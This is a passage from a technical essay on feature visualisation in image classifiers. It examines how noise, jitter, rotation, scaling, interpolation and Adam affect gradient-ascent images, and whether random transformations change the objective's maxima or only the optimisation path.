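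Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour state the low-pass result for any perturbation, but it holds only for noise spread over a continuous range. With no noise, the response is flat, as they show. Most of their analysis uses independent Gaussian noise, which ignores the structure of natural images. The result also doesn't apply to jitter, because shifting an image changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the image, whereas the derivation needs changes drawn from the same distribution everywhere.

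They also show that the choice of noise level can alter the result. With squared gradients, saliency maps made at different noise levels can contradict each other, since each reflects a different band of frequencies. The same should be true of gradient ascent. An image made with heavy noise shows the features that survive it, but the unit may also respond to others.

The other paper, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connects these frequencies to the visible noise in gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that sharp changes in a network's function produce high spatial frequencies in its gradient. If so, smoothing the function with noise should also make the gradient smoother across the image. The theorem applies only if neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. The argument also treats the image as continuous,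 relies on a theory of very wide networks, and concerns only the highest frequencies. An ascent often starts from random noise, whose neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated, so the theorem may not apply at the start, when smoothing is most needed.

They also measured how much SmoothGrad lowers the average spatial frequency of gradient maps, again in arbitrary units. The first two networks in the table are their small convolutional ones, the first with ordinary ReLU and the second with rounded ReLU.

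| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Small network with rounded ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 |

Noise lowered the average frequency by 27% in the ReLU network but by only 3% in its smoother counterpart, as one would expect if noise mainly removes the effects of sharp corners. It lowered the average frequency by 6% in ResNet50 and by less than 1% in the vision transformer.

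That last figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise helps by smoothing the gradient across the image, because Fort and Whitaker's method and MACO both used noise on vision transformers, apparently with some benefit. Perhaps gradients at half-finished images respond more strongly to noise than gradients at photographs. The measure could also have missed something, because Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked the values in each map before taking the Fourier transform, which hides the size of isolated specks. If neither explanation is right, noise must help transformers in some way that has little to do with how smooth the gradient is across the image.

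Smoothing makes saliency maps less faithful to the network. The smoothed gradient belongs to a different function, and a reader may attribute that function's behaviour to the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the original and smoothed gradients, summed over the data. They estimate it from the change in average frequency, which was 0.104 for the small ReLU network and 0.001 for the transformer. The estimate is crude, since two maps with the same average frequency can highlight entirely different pixels.

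In activation maximisation, the gap matters in practice because the ascent produces an image that suits the smoothed function, but the researcher uses it as a picture of what the original unit detects. The researcher can check how strongly the image activates the original unit. If the logits in the MACO ablation were measured on the finished images without added noise, then using noise without crops lowered the logit by about 30% and made the images slightly more natural.

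## What do rotation and scaling add to shifts?

Whole-pixel jitter moves the image without changing its pixel values. Rotation and scaling also turn or resize every detail, move the outer parts of the image further than the centre, and replace the pixel values with interpolated ones. A 5-degree rotation has all three effects at once, so any of them could explain a cleaner picture.

### Patterns that turn or change size

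*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* proves that a network gives the same output for an image and any shifted copy if every stride is 1 and the network ends by summing each channel over all positions. A shift only moves the activations, and the sum does not depend on where they are.

Rotating or scaling a pattern, unlike shifting it, can change how strongly a filter responds. A filter that detects vertical edges responds strongly to a vertical edge anywhere in the image, but hardly at all if the edge is rotated to horizontal. Similarly, a filter that matches stripes 2 pixels wide does not match stripes 4 pixels wide. Averaging over rotations and scalings therefore changes the objective even in a network with no sampling grid.

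Rotating an image by a few degrees affects a small filter mainly by shifting the patch it covers, and the turn has little effect. The corner of a 7 by 7 filter is 4.2 pixels from the filter's centre, so a 5-degree rotation moves the pattern there by only 0.4 pixels relative to the centre, while the patch as a whole may move by 8 pixels or more. In the early layers, a slight rotation is therefore mostly a set of local shifts that vary across the image. Azulay and Weiss make a similar point about smooth transformations in general. Pooling absorbs some of this movement, and *CyCNN* (2020) describes pooling as approximately invariant to small shifts, rotations and scalings. The turn has more effect on units deep in the network, which respond to how parts are arranged over a hundred pixels or more.

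In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how fast a classifier's output changes as an image begins to shift, rotate or shear. They calculated each layer's share of this change in ResNet-50 and found almost identical shares for shifts, rotations and scalings. They conclude that aliasing is the main cause in every case. This counts against a special sensitivity to rotation, but the shares would also be similar if small filters respond to a slight rotation as a set of local shifts. The shares don't show how large the total response to each transformation is.

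The same work points to a limit of whole-pixel jitter. An activation function such as ReLU treats each value separately, so applying it before or after a whole-pixel shift gives the same result. With a fractional shift, the order matters, because ReLU creates sharp corners that the pixel grid can't represent exactly. Rotation moves most of the image by fractions of a pixel, so it averages over errors that whole-pixel jitter leaves unchanged.

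Rotation and scaling differ more clearly when the transformations are larger. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs and compared the network's activations before and after. Small transformations changed the activations dramatically in the first layer and less in the seventh. The final classification was stable under shifts and scalings but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry. One likely reason is that photographs show objects at many sizes but seldom tilted.

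According to *Manitest* (2015), ordinary convolutional networks are not invariant even to slight combinations of shifts, rotations and scalings, but training on transformed copies of the data can make a classifier much more invariant. It is less clear how invariance changes from layer to layer. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier work in which invariance to rotation, rescaling and flips peaked in the middle layers.

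Single units can be even more selective. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation, and its response falls gradually as the curve rotates. Curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation inhibit it most strongly. The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, so they are much more sensitive to rotation than to scaling.

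Cammarata and colleagues also found that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. Averaging over rotations of a few degrees should smooth out these jumps while preserving the broad preference for an orientation. That would be an advantage over shifts, at least for neurons like these.

Strong scale invariance seems to be uncommon inside a network. Longon searched ResNet18 for scale-invariant channels, using a twofold enlargement as part of the test. About 18% of the channels passed in the two best blocks, and several blocks had none. The test requires the block to combine the two versions in a particular way, so it could miss channels that achieve invariance differently. This enlargement is also far larger than the factor of 1.05 in the 2017 recipe.

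Azulay and Weiss placed small photographs in a black frame and found that enlarging them from 100 to 101 pixels could change a classifier's answer, as a one-pixel shift can. Unlike the shift, enlarging a photograph also recalculates its pixel values, so part of the effect may come from interpolation.

The same problem affects larger rescalings. *The Effect of Learning Strategy versus Inherent Architecture Properties* (2018) found that shrinking faces hurt accuracy more than enlarging them by the same factor, and suggested lost resolution as a possible reason.

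### Movement grows with distance from the centre

A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). Scaling by a factor s moves it by r(s − 1). The table gives the movement in pixels, assuming both transformations leave the centre of the image in place.

| Distance from the centre | Rotation by 1° | Rotation by 5° | Scaling by 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
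| 50 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 158, the corner of a 224-pixel image | 2.8 | 13.8 | 7.9 |

Rotation moves a point around the centre and scaling moves it towards or away from the centre. Together they spread each outer point over a small two-dimensional area, as jitter does. With the largest settings in the 2017 recipe, a point 100 pixels from the centre can move about 9 pixels to either side and 5 pixels in or out. This spreading should weaken the fine patterns that the sampling grid leaves in the gradient. Rotation and scaling barely move points near the centre, so fine noise could survive there.

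An experiment with finished adversarial images suggests that the distance a rotation moves pixels matters more than its angle. Wan, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, rotated such images by 1 degree before giving them to networks that had not been used to make them. On images 299 pixels wide, this raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the attack had used a single network. It did not raise the rate on images 32 pixels wide. A 1-degree rotation moves the corners of the larger images by 3.7 pixels and those of the smaller images by 0.4. The two sets of images also came from different datasets and were tested on different networks, so size may not fully explain the difference in results.

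Jitter removes the undisturbed spot at the centre, which may be why the 2017 recipe jitters both before and after rotation. If it jittered only after rotation, the pixels at the centre of the optimised image would always be at the pivot. They would move by whole pixels, but rotation would never disturb their fine detail. Jittering before rotation brings different parts of the image to the pivot, and jittering again afterwards changes where the pivot falls in the network's input. *Feature Visualization* gives no reason for the second jitter, so this is only a plausible explanation.

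The fixed centre can also be useful, and may be why Longon could keep rotation and scaling for the central neurons in early blocks of ResNet18, where jitter was a problem. A neuron at the end of the first of these blocks responds to a patch about 43 pixels wide, and a 5-degree rotation moves the edges of that patch by only about 2 pixels.

### What interpolation removes

After a rotation, most of the new pixels lie between old ones. Linear interpolation fills them in with weighted averages. Along one row, a new pixel at a fraction d of the way from old pixel a to its neighbour b has the value

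(1 − d)a + db

If a row alternates between 1 and −1, shifting it by d of a pixel with linear interpolation turns each 1 into (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d. The whole pattern is multiplied by this factor, so a quarter-pixel shift halves it and a half-pixel shift removes it. Broader patterns lose less. After a half-pixel shift, a wave with a period of P pixels keeps cos(π/P) of its amplitude, which is 71% for a period of 4 pixels and 92% for a period of 8.

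The backward pass applies the transpose, which splits each new pixel's gradient between the two old pixels in the same proportions. When all the new pixels have the same offset, an old pixel receives (1 − d)gₖ + dgₖ₋₁, where gₖ and gₖ₋₁ are the gradients at two neighbouring new pixels. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, interpolation again multiplies it by 1 − 2d. Interpolation therefore reduces the finest detail in both the network's input and the gradient that updates the image.

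Interpolation can slow the growth of fine noise even when whole-pixel jitter has no effect, as when the objective is half the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient is then TᵀTx, where T is the interpolated shift. Interpolation therefore acts in both the forward and backward passes, and an offset of d pixels multiplies the pixel-to-pixel alternation in the gradient by (1 − 2d)². If all offsets between 0 and 1 are equally common, this factor averages 1/3, so stripes one pixel wide grow at a third of the normal rate. A one-pixel chequerboard grows at a ninth of the normal rate, because interpolation weakens it both horizontally and vertically, while a wave with a period of 8 pixels grows at 90%.

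This happens at nearly every step of the 2017 recipe, because only one of its 55 combinations of angle and scale factor leaves the image unrotated and at its original size. Near the pivot, though, the offsets are close to zero and interpolation removes almost nothing, so the jitter before and after rotation also helps here.

Interpolation loss cannot be the only reason random transformations work. Whole-pixel jitter causes no such loss, yet it reduced the chequerboard in DeepDream images and made Mahendran and Vedaldi's "tree frog" crisper. Interpolation also has little effect on patterns with a period of 8 pixels or more, so it could explain why speckle disappears but not why an eye or a dog's face replaces it.

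### Comparisons of shifts, rotations and scalings

Published comparisons seldom test one transformation at a time. Code accompanying the 2017 article, for example, combines jitter, rotation and scaling in one run. The jitter is only 1 pixel, but at the middle of an edge of the 64-pixel image, the largest rotation moves the image by 2.8 pixels and the largest enlargement by 3.2. Rotation and scaling may therefore account for much of the improvement.

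Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested four transformation strengths on their diffusion model, but they raised jitter, rotation and scaling together. The mildest setting was best for most of the six ordinary channels they compared, and they adopted it for their main results. Dense, repeating high-frequency artefacts remained without transformations. The structure washed out with jitter of 8 units, rotation of 15 degrees and a scale of 1.2, and with stronger settings.

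Results varied more for features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed activations into more specific features. Strong transformations turned one muddy, crowd-like picture into clear cables that matched the training images. The transformations can evidently do more than remove fine noise, but the test doesn't show which transformation made the difference.

In *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested rotation without jitter. They raised a class score until the network was confident enough, rotated the image by 10 degrees, and repeated this 36 times to complete a full turn. Plain ascent gave high-frequency patterns, but adding the rotations produced recognisable features, such as the edges of a hexagon for the class "soccer ball". Their method also includes symmetry operations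 and scaling, but the pictures they present come from rotation.

Their procedure loses much more to interpolation than the usual method does, because it rotates the image itself and keeps the result. If they used linear interpolation with evenly spread offsets, a wave with a period of 4 pixels would typically keep less than 0.1% of its strength after a full turn, and one with a period of 8 pixels about 16%. The ascent can add new detail between rotations, but older noise keeps fading. The usual method rotates a copy and uses it for only one step, so interpolation slows the growth of noise without erasing what is already in the image.

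Li and colleagues report that repeated rotation worked better than building the transformations into the objective. The blur that accumulates over repeated rotations might be one reason, though none of the runs compares the rotations with an equal amount of blur. The choice of classes may also have helped, since soccer balls, basketballs, golf balls and bubbles look much the same from any angle.

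Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, came closer to comparing the transformations one by one. They visualised a channel in a small network that had learned to find artificial square lesions in brain scans. Every 50 iterations, in runs of 256, they applied one transformation. Shifts made the pattern denser, resizing tended to make it sharper, and random crops enlarged and smoothed it. Shifts, rotations and resizing all left artefacts at the edges. (Their "jitter" is a random change in brightness, not a shift.)

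Eitel and colleagues also varied the interpolation method, which can visibly change the result. Bilinear interpolation seemed to give more contrast than the smoother bicubic method, and it kept the picture fine-grained, which copying the nearest pixel did not. But these pictures show only one channel, and each run used about five transformations, far fewer than the thousands in the 2017 recipe.

Research on adversarial attacks provides the best numbers, though they measure how well a pattern fools other networks, not how recognisable it looks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The padding also shifts the image. The paper compared this with alternatives including rotation and flipping, and resizing with padding produced the patterns that fooled other networks best.

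*The Scissors Effect* tested resizing and shifting separately and found that resizing had about four times the effect. Resizing and padding together raised the success rate of adversarial patterns made on an ordinary ResNet-50 against four other networks from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for patterns made on a network trained to resist such patterns. The paper proposes that resizing distorts the gradients of both networks but averages away noise only where there is much to remove.

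Blur alone doesn't seem to account for this. *The Scissors Effect* also found that a fixed linear operation on the gradient could not describe the effect of resizing and padding. Interpolation may still contribute, because the experiment separates resizing from shifting but doesn't separate the change in size from the loss of detail.

### How to separate the turn from the blur

Nobody appears to have separated interpolation loss from the geometric effect in activation maximisation. The simplest way to try would be to rotate by multiples of 90 degrees, which moves every pixel to another grid position and so needs no interpolation. If this worked as well as rotation by a few degrees, interpolation loss could not be essential.

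A quarter turn is a drastic change, however. When Wan and colleagues gave classifiers photographs rotated by 90 degrees and flipped, error rates on the larger images rose from 0–8% to 43–55%. A curve detector would also receive curves at orientations that inhibit it. A poor result could therefore simply mean that the rotations were too large. The test would be fairer for textures and other features without a preferred orientation.

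A better experiment would keep the angles small and remove the blur. Software can build a small rotation from three steps that slide rows or columns sideways by varying amounts. It can slide a row by a fraction of a pixel by changing the phases of its waves, which leaves almost all of their strengths unchanged. Four runs with the same whole-pixel jitter would then separate the effects:

| Added to whole-pixel jitter | Patterns turn | Fine detail fades |
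|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Shifts by a random fraction of a pixel, with linear interpolation | No | Yes |
| Small rotations that preserve the wave strengths | Yes | Almost none |
| Small rotations with linear interpolation | Yes | Yes |

If the fractional shifts removed as much noise as the ordinary rotations, interpolation would be enough to explain the cleaner image. If recognisable objects appeared more often only in the two runs with rotation, the rotation itself would matter. The same design would work for scaling if slight enlargements replaced the rotations.

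## Do transformations change which images score highest, or only the path to them?

Cancelled grid patterns, blurred gradients and interpolation losses all concern a single step of the ascent. Over a whole run, random transformations could produce a recognisable image in two ways. They could change which image scores highest, from noise on f to a dog's face on the averaged objective F. Or they could change only the path the ascent takes. Noise and the face would then both be high points of F as well as f, but the transformations would keep the noise from building up, so the ascent would reach the face first.

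The answer affects how to interpret the picture. If F has different maxima from f, the picture shows what excites the unit across a range of shifts and rotations, which is not quite what the researcher asked. If only the path differs, the picture is close to an ordinary maximum of f, and the researcher could turn the transformations off near the end and keep roughly the same picture.

### Why averaging lowers a sharp peak

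The argument for a changed objective is easiest to follow with pixel noise. Let d be a small random change to the image that is zero on average. A second-order expansion of f gives

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d + ½ dᵀHd

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of f changes from place to place. Averaging over d removes the middle term and leaves

E[f(x + d)] ≈ f(x) + ½ tr(ΣH)

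Here Σ is the covariance matrix of d, which describes how much each pixel value varies and which ones vary together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If every pixel value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the correction is ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives. At a peak these are negative or zero, and they are more negative at sharper peaks, so the correction lowers sharp peaks the most.

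For example, suppose f depends on a single pixel and has two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One has height 10 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other has height 5 and standard deviation 1. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 to the pixel lowers the average score to 3.2 at the narrow peak but only to 4.8 at the broad one, so the averaged objective ranks the broad peak higher.

The formula gets this order right but the size badly wrong, giving −35 for the narrow peak. It assumes that f keeps curving downwards as it does at the top, whereas the real peak flattens out at zero. Networks made of ReLU and max pooling cause a different problem. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no change. The true average does change, because noise moves the image across the boundaries between linear pieces. The formula is therefore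 more useful for explaining why sharp peaks should lose value than for calculating how much they lose.

A shift also changes the image by an amount d, whose size depends on the pattern. A one-pixel shift changes each pixel by at most a fifth of the stripes' amplitude if the stripes have a period of 32 pixels, but by twice their amplitude if the stripes are one pixel wide. The same jitter therefore changes the fine pattern about ten times as much, which should lower its average score more wherever f curves downwards.

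### Shifts wider than the pattern

With jitter, d does not average to zero, because the average of the shifted copies is a blurred version of the image. It is simpler to treat the score as a function of the shift. If g(s) is the score of the image after a shift of s pixels, and the shifts are zero on average, then

E[g(s)] ≈ g(0) + ½ Var(s) g″(0)

where Var(s) is the variance of the shifts. For whole-pixel shifts from −8 to 8 it is 24. Suppose a unit detects stripes at one fixed position, so its score is 1 when the stripes line up and follows a cosine as they move. The table compares the formula with the exact average.

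| Period of the stripes in pixels | Second-order estimate | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 17 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | −28.6 | 0.06 |

The sharp-peak formula is a good estimate when the shifts are much smaller than the period. Once the shifts exceed the period, the stripes come back into line with the unit, and the average settles near the mean of a full cycle, however sharp the original peak was. This happens with fine noise, so the formula is least reliable for the case that matters most.

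Averaging over a full cycle also limits how much of its score a pattern can lose. For the filter with weights 1 and −1, stride 2 and ReLU, jitter only halved the alternating image's score, and wider jitter doesn't lower it further. If the alternating image scored more than twice as high as the best smooth image before averaging, it would still score higher afterwards, even if the smooth image lost nothing. So F can have different maxima from f, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that F's maxima are free of noise.

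### One picture, two scores

A direct test is to compare the plain and averaged scores of the same images. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this with CLIP and a GAN, a generator that turns a short code into a natural-looking picture. They used gradient ascent to adjust the code so that the picture matched a text. Their averaged score used random changes of colour, position and size, and random blank patches.

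In one experiment, ascent started from a picture of a dog with the prompt "A photo of a cat". Ascent on the plain score only slightly changed the dog's colours, while ascent on the averaged score quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain score rose by a similar amount in both runs, but in the first run the averaged score did not rise to match.

This is good evidence that the two objectives rank images differently, because the plain score barely separated the recoloured dog from the cat, while the averaged score clearly favoured the cat. The path may also matter, since ascent on the plain score could have reached the cat with about the same score but stayed close to where it began.

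Liu and colleagues also tried to raise a photograph's score with the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction of the gradient. The attacked photograph looked almost identical and had a much higher plain score, but the averaged score resisted the attack. If they used the standard form of the attack, which takes a single step, the resistance can't have built up over many steps and must come from the averaged objective and its gradient.

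The path still mattered after FuseDream changed the objective to a score averaged over random transformations. Gradient ascent on this score could get stuck at poor local maxima, so FuseDream drew 10,000 random codes, kept up to 15 of the highest-scoring ones, and optimised them together with the weights used to mix them. The paper describes the new problem as equivalent to the old one but easier to optimise. This method gave higher averaged scores, and images with higher averaged scores tended to match the text better. However, all these results show less about pixel noise, because the GAN already keeps images fairly natural.

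Transformations prevent other kinds of nonsense besides pixel noise. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) optimised the positions, thicknesses and colours of 256 curved strokes instead of pixels. Each of 250 steps summed the CLIP similarity over eight copies of the drawing with random perspective changes and crops. Without these transformations, the drawings scored high but made no sense to people. Strokes are poorly suited to drawing one-pixel speckle, so a changed objective explains this result more easily than specks building up pixel by pixel.

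With the same transformations and number of steps, optimising pixels instead of strokes gave interesting textures but failed to compose shapes. Strokes both limit which images are possible and change the path to them, so the comparison doesn't show which effect helped.

Transformations can also change the subject of a picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw the same channel's image change from a muddy crowd to clear cables in both of their noise conditions, which makes an accident of one run less likely. They suggest that strong transformations can expose another facet of the same feature. The cables could be the highest-scoring image on F, or just a maximum that the ascent reaches more easily with large transformations.

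### What builds up over 2,560 steps

The case for a changed path starts with how the steps add up. If 2,560 equal steps all push one component of the image the same way, the total is 2,560 times a single push, but if each push is in a random direction, most of them cancel and the total is typically √2,560, or about 51, times a single push.

Plain ascent changes the image only a little at each step, so the gradient at a given speck often points the same way for a long time. Random transformations can make its direction vary randomly from step to step. A push towards an eye or an ear can stay steady if it moves with the image, and after 2,560 steps the steady pushes would add up to about 50 times as much as the random ones.

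This example doesn't really distinguish between the two positions. If the pushes on a speck average to zero, the averaged gradient has no component that strengthens the speck, so F has a different slope from f. The factor of 51 is only sampling error from estimating F with one random copy at a time.

A real path effect would have to suppress something that F favours. Randomness alone doesn't do that under the plain update rule. Suppose the pushes on a component have an average m and a standard deviation s, with m = 0.1s. After 2,560 steps, the average adds up to 256s and the random part to about 51s, so the component has grown about as much as it would have without the randomness.

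Max pooling gives a better example of a path effect, because plain ascent can turn a small initial difference between values in a pooling window into a bright speck, even though a smooth patch would score just as well. If jitter keeps changing which values share a window and which one is largest, the initial difference is less likely to grow into a speck. The transformations could then change the finished image even if the speck and the patch still had the same F.

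### How Adam slows an uncertain coordinate

The optimiser can turn randomness into a much stronger brake. Adam keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The average of the squares is roughly m² + s², so the average step is roughly proportional to

m / √(m² + s²)

Without randomness, s is zero and the coordinate moves at the full rate, however small m is. If m = 0.1s, the result is 0.1/√1.01, so the coordinate moves at about a tenth of the full rate.

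*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) explains this by splitting Adam's step into two parts. The sign of the average gradient sets the direction, and the relative variance, s²/m², sets how far each coordinate moves. The paper is about training network weights, but the update rule is the same for pixels.

The next table gives the average step from the formula, in units of the step size, for a coarse coordinate with m = 1 and a fine one with m = 0.1. The random part, when present, has s = 1 for both.

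| Update rule | Coarse coordinate | Fine coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no randomness | 1 | 0.1 |
| Plain, with randomness | 1 | 0.1 |
| Adam, no randomness | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, with randomness | 0.71 | 0.10 |

So Adam without transformations removes the coarse coordinate's natural advantage, and the randomness restores most of it. Some of the benefit of transformations in runs with Adam may therefore come from correcting a problem that Adam causes. *Feature Visualization* hints at this in its comparison of the steepest directions under different measures of distance. Under the L∞ measure, which limits the largest change to any pixel, the steepest direction contained more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient. That direction moves every pixel by the same amount according to the sign of its gradient, as Adam does without randomness.

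The formula describes an average over many steps. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) proves that the exact split into mean and variance holds only when both running averages have the same memory. Adam's usual settings give the gradient a memory of about 10 steps and its square about 1,000. If successive gradients are independent and Gaussian, the running average of a gradient with m = 0.1s would have the wrong sign about a third of the time with a 10-step memory. The coordinate therefore often moves the wrong way, although on average it drifts slowly in the right direction.

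The choice of coordinates also matters, because Adam scales the step for each coordinate separately. When the coordinates are pixels, each one's gradient mixes coarse and fine detail, so Adam can't slow one without the other. In a Fourier basis, each coordinate belongs to one spatial frequency. If part of the gradient stays in place when the image moves, jitter flips the sign of that part's fine waves much more often than its coarse waves, so Adam slows the fine waves more. This could be one reason why Olah and colleagues got better pictures with transformations and the Fourier basis together than with either alone. The explanation depends on the gradient's fine waves having the larger relative variance, which would be easy to measure during a run.

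Adam changes the path to the maxima of F but not their location. Where the gradient of F is zero, m is zero for every coordinate and the average step is also zero. Adam isn't necessary for a good picture either, since Fort and Whitaker used plain stochastic gradient descent.

### A route that leaves the maxima alone

Preconditioning can reduce visible noise without randomness by changing the path of the ascent. Olah and colleagues came to it through methods that blur the gradient rather than the image. They noted that blurring the gradient suppresses high frequencies but still lets them form if the gradient consistently points toward them. They explained that this blurring is equivalent to ordinary ascent in a stretched version of image space, where movement along the high frequencies is slow. It changes the direction and speed of the ascent but not the maxima.

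Suppose an image consists of a coarse wave of strength a and a fine wave of strength b, and f is highest when both equal 1. If each step of plain ascent closes a tenth of the remaining gap, both strengths reach 0.995 after 50 steps. If a preconditioner slows the fine wave a hundredfold, a still reaches 0.995 after 50 steps but b reaches only 0.05, and the image looks smooth. By 2,560 steps b has reached 0.92 and is still rising towards 1, so the image looked smooth at step 50 only because the ascent hadn't finished.

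When the objective has several maxima, the preconditioner can change the final image. Each maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the ascent reaches it. Stretching the space changes the shapes of the basins, so the same starting noise may lead to a different maximum. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats this suggestion for its own Fourier method.

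Olah and colleagues were unsure which of these effects they had seen. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that ordinary ascent had not converged and that the preconditioner might only be speeding it up. But the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was off, which suggests that it leads the ascent to different maxima. They also warned that fair comparisons are hard because each method needs its own settings.

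The second observation is weaker than it looks, because the two-wave example, which has only one maximum, would also give a smooth image after 50 steps. Likewise, a clean image after 2,560 steps with random transformations doesn't prove that F has a clean maximum, since more steps may still add noise.

### When the path acts like an objective

The line between path and objective is less sharp than it seems. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied training with small random batches and a learning rate that is small but not negligible. They proved that the average path stays close to the path of smooth descent on a modified loss, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the batch gradients. For gradient ascent on an image, with each transformation in the role of a batch, the corresponding objective would be

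F(x) − (η/4) E[‖Tᵀ∇f(Tx)‖²]

where η is the step size and the double bars denote the length of the gradient.

Suppose two images have the same F. At the first, the gradient has length 1 for every transformation. At the second, it has length 10 but points in opposite directions for different transformations, so the average is small. With a step size of η = 0.05, the penalty is 0.0125 for the first image and 1.25 for the second. An ascent with finite random steps would therefore tend to leave the second image, even though both have the same F.

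With few copies per step, the penalty from disagreement should grow with the step size and shrink with the number of copies. A researcher could test this by cutting the step size tenfold and taking ten times as many steps. If the images became noisier, finite random steps would be part of the explanation.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 2017 recipe, which uses Adam and draws a new transformation at each step instead of working through a fixed set. Smith and colleagues also assume that one pass through the set moves the parameters only slightly, which they call an extreme approximation. Still, their result shows that randomness could change where an ascent ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

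### Switching the transformations off

If the transformations only guide the ascent to a good basin, removing them once the image has reached it should not make the image worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi came close to testing this when they ran their final 50 iterations without jitter, which did not change the look of their reconstructions.

Their result is little evidence on whether transformations change which images score highest. The 50 extra iterations used a tenth of the original learning rate, so they were equivalent to only about five of the earlier ones. They also kept the penalty on rough images in their objective and did not use the extra iterations for activation maximisation.

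A more informative run would continue for hundreds of steps at the full learning rate with no other regulariser. It would also restart the optimiser when the randomness stops, because Adam's slowly decaying average of squared gradients would otherwise keep updates to the formerly uncertain coordinates small for hundreds more steps.

If the image stayed recognisable and f rose only a little, the transformations would have been necessary only for finding a good maximum of f. If noise spread over the image and f rose a lot, the image was not at a maximum of f. This could happen because the transformations changed the objective or because they only slowed the growth of noise, just as the fine wave would grow faster without the preconditioner. A second run could distinguish these explanations by keeping the transformations on for many times the usual number of steps. If noise eventually appeared,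 that would suggest slow growth, while an image that stayed clean would suggest a clean maximum of F.

Two results suggest that noise would spread. Liu and colleagues found it easy to raise the plain CLIP score close to any image. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton ran plain ascent on an ordinary ResNet-50, starting from a photograph, and this only made the photograph grainy. However, they were aiming for a different class from the one in the photograph, and an image that already scores highly for its target might be more stable.

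### Averaging over many copies at once

Using many transformed copies per step leaves F unchanged but makes the estimate of its gradient less random. With 25 independent copies, the random part is a fifth as large as with one copy. If the randomness itself cleans up the image, the benefit should fade as the number of copies grows, whereas if F is responsible, more copies should do no harm.

Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient over 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 or 75 noisy copies of the image, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 300 steps. Images made with one copy looked slightly less developed than those made with more, and a terrier had fewer ears. Beyond 20 copies they saw little difference. The random part of the gradient is 12% as large with 75 copies as with one, so randomness was evidently not what made these pictures recognisable.

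Changing the noise level, which changes F, had a more visible effect. At high levels the ascent tended to produce one coherent object, while at low levels it scattered features across the image. The networks' training probably changed along with the noise level, so the change in F may not explain the whole difference. The whole experiment is also limited because training on noise had already made the network easier to visualise, and pixel noise may not behave like jitter.

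Other methods that use many copies give limited support to the same conclusion. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), a method for making pictures from text, uses many randomly altered copies specifically to make each update less noisy, which would be counterproductive if the benefit came from that noise. Ghiasi and colleagues got only slight improvements from larger sets of recoloured copies. How far random components cancel relative to a steady one depends only on the total number of copies. In Fort and Whitaker's runs, 100 steps of 32 copies leave a random component about 1.8% as large as a steady one, compared with 2% for 2,560 steps of one copy.

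*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) goes further, using 1,000 Adam steps with 32 views each and random changes of colour, position and blank patches. An ordinary CLIP model gave interpretable images, but with noticeably more high-frequency noise than models trained to resist adversarial patterns. Over 32,000 views, pushes that vary randomly between views should shrink to about 0.6% of the size of steady ones, so the remaining noise is probably a pattern that survives the transformations and scores well on F itself. The paper leaves the extra views out of its main experiments because they would measure something different from the model's ordinary score, so it treats the transformations as a change of objective.

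These results are evidence against randomness being essential. They don't rule out every path effect, because ascent using the exact gradient of F also follows a different route from ascent using the gradient of f, and may stop at a different maximum even when the same image scores highest under both functions.

### Reusing one fixed set

A researcher could remove the randomness by drawing one set of transformations and averaging over it at every step. If the images were as good as those made with fresh draws, averaging would be enough without the randomness.

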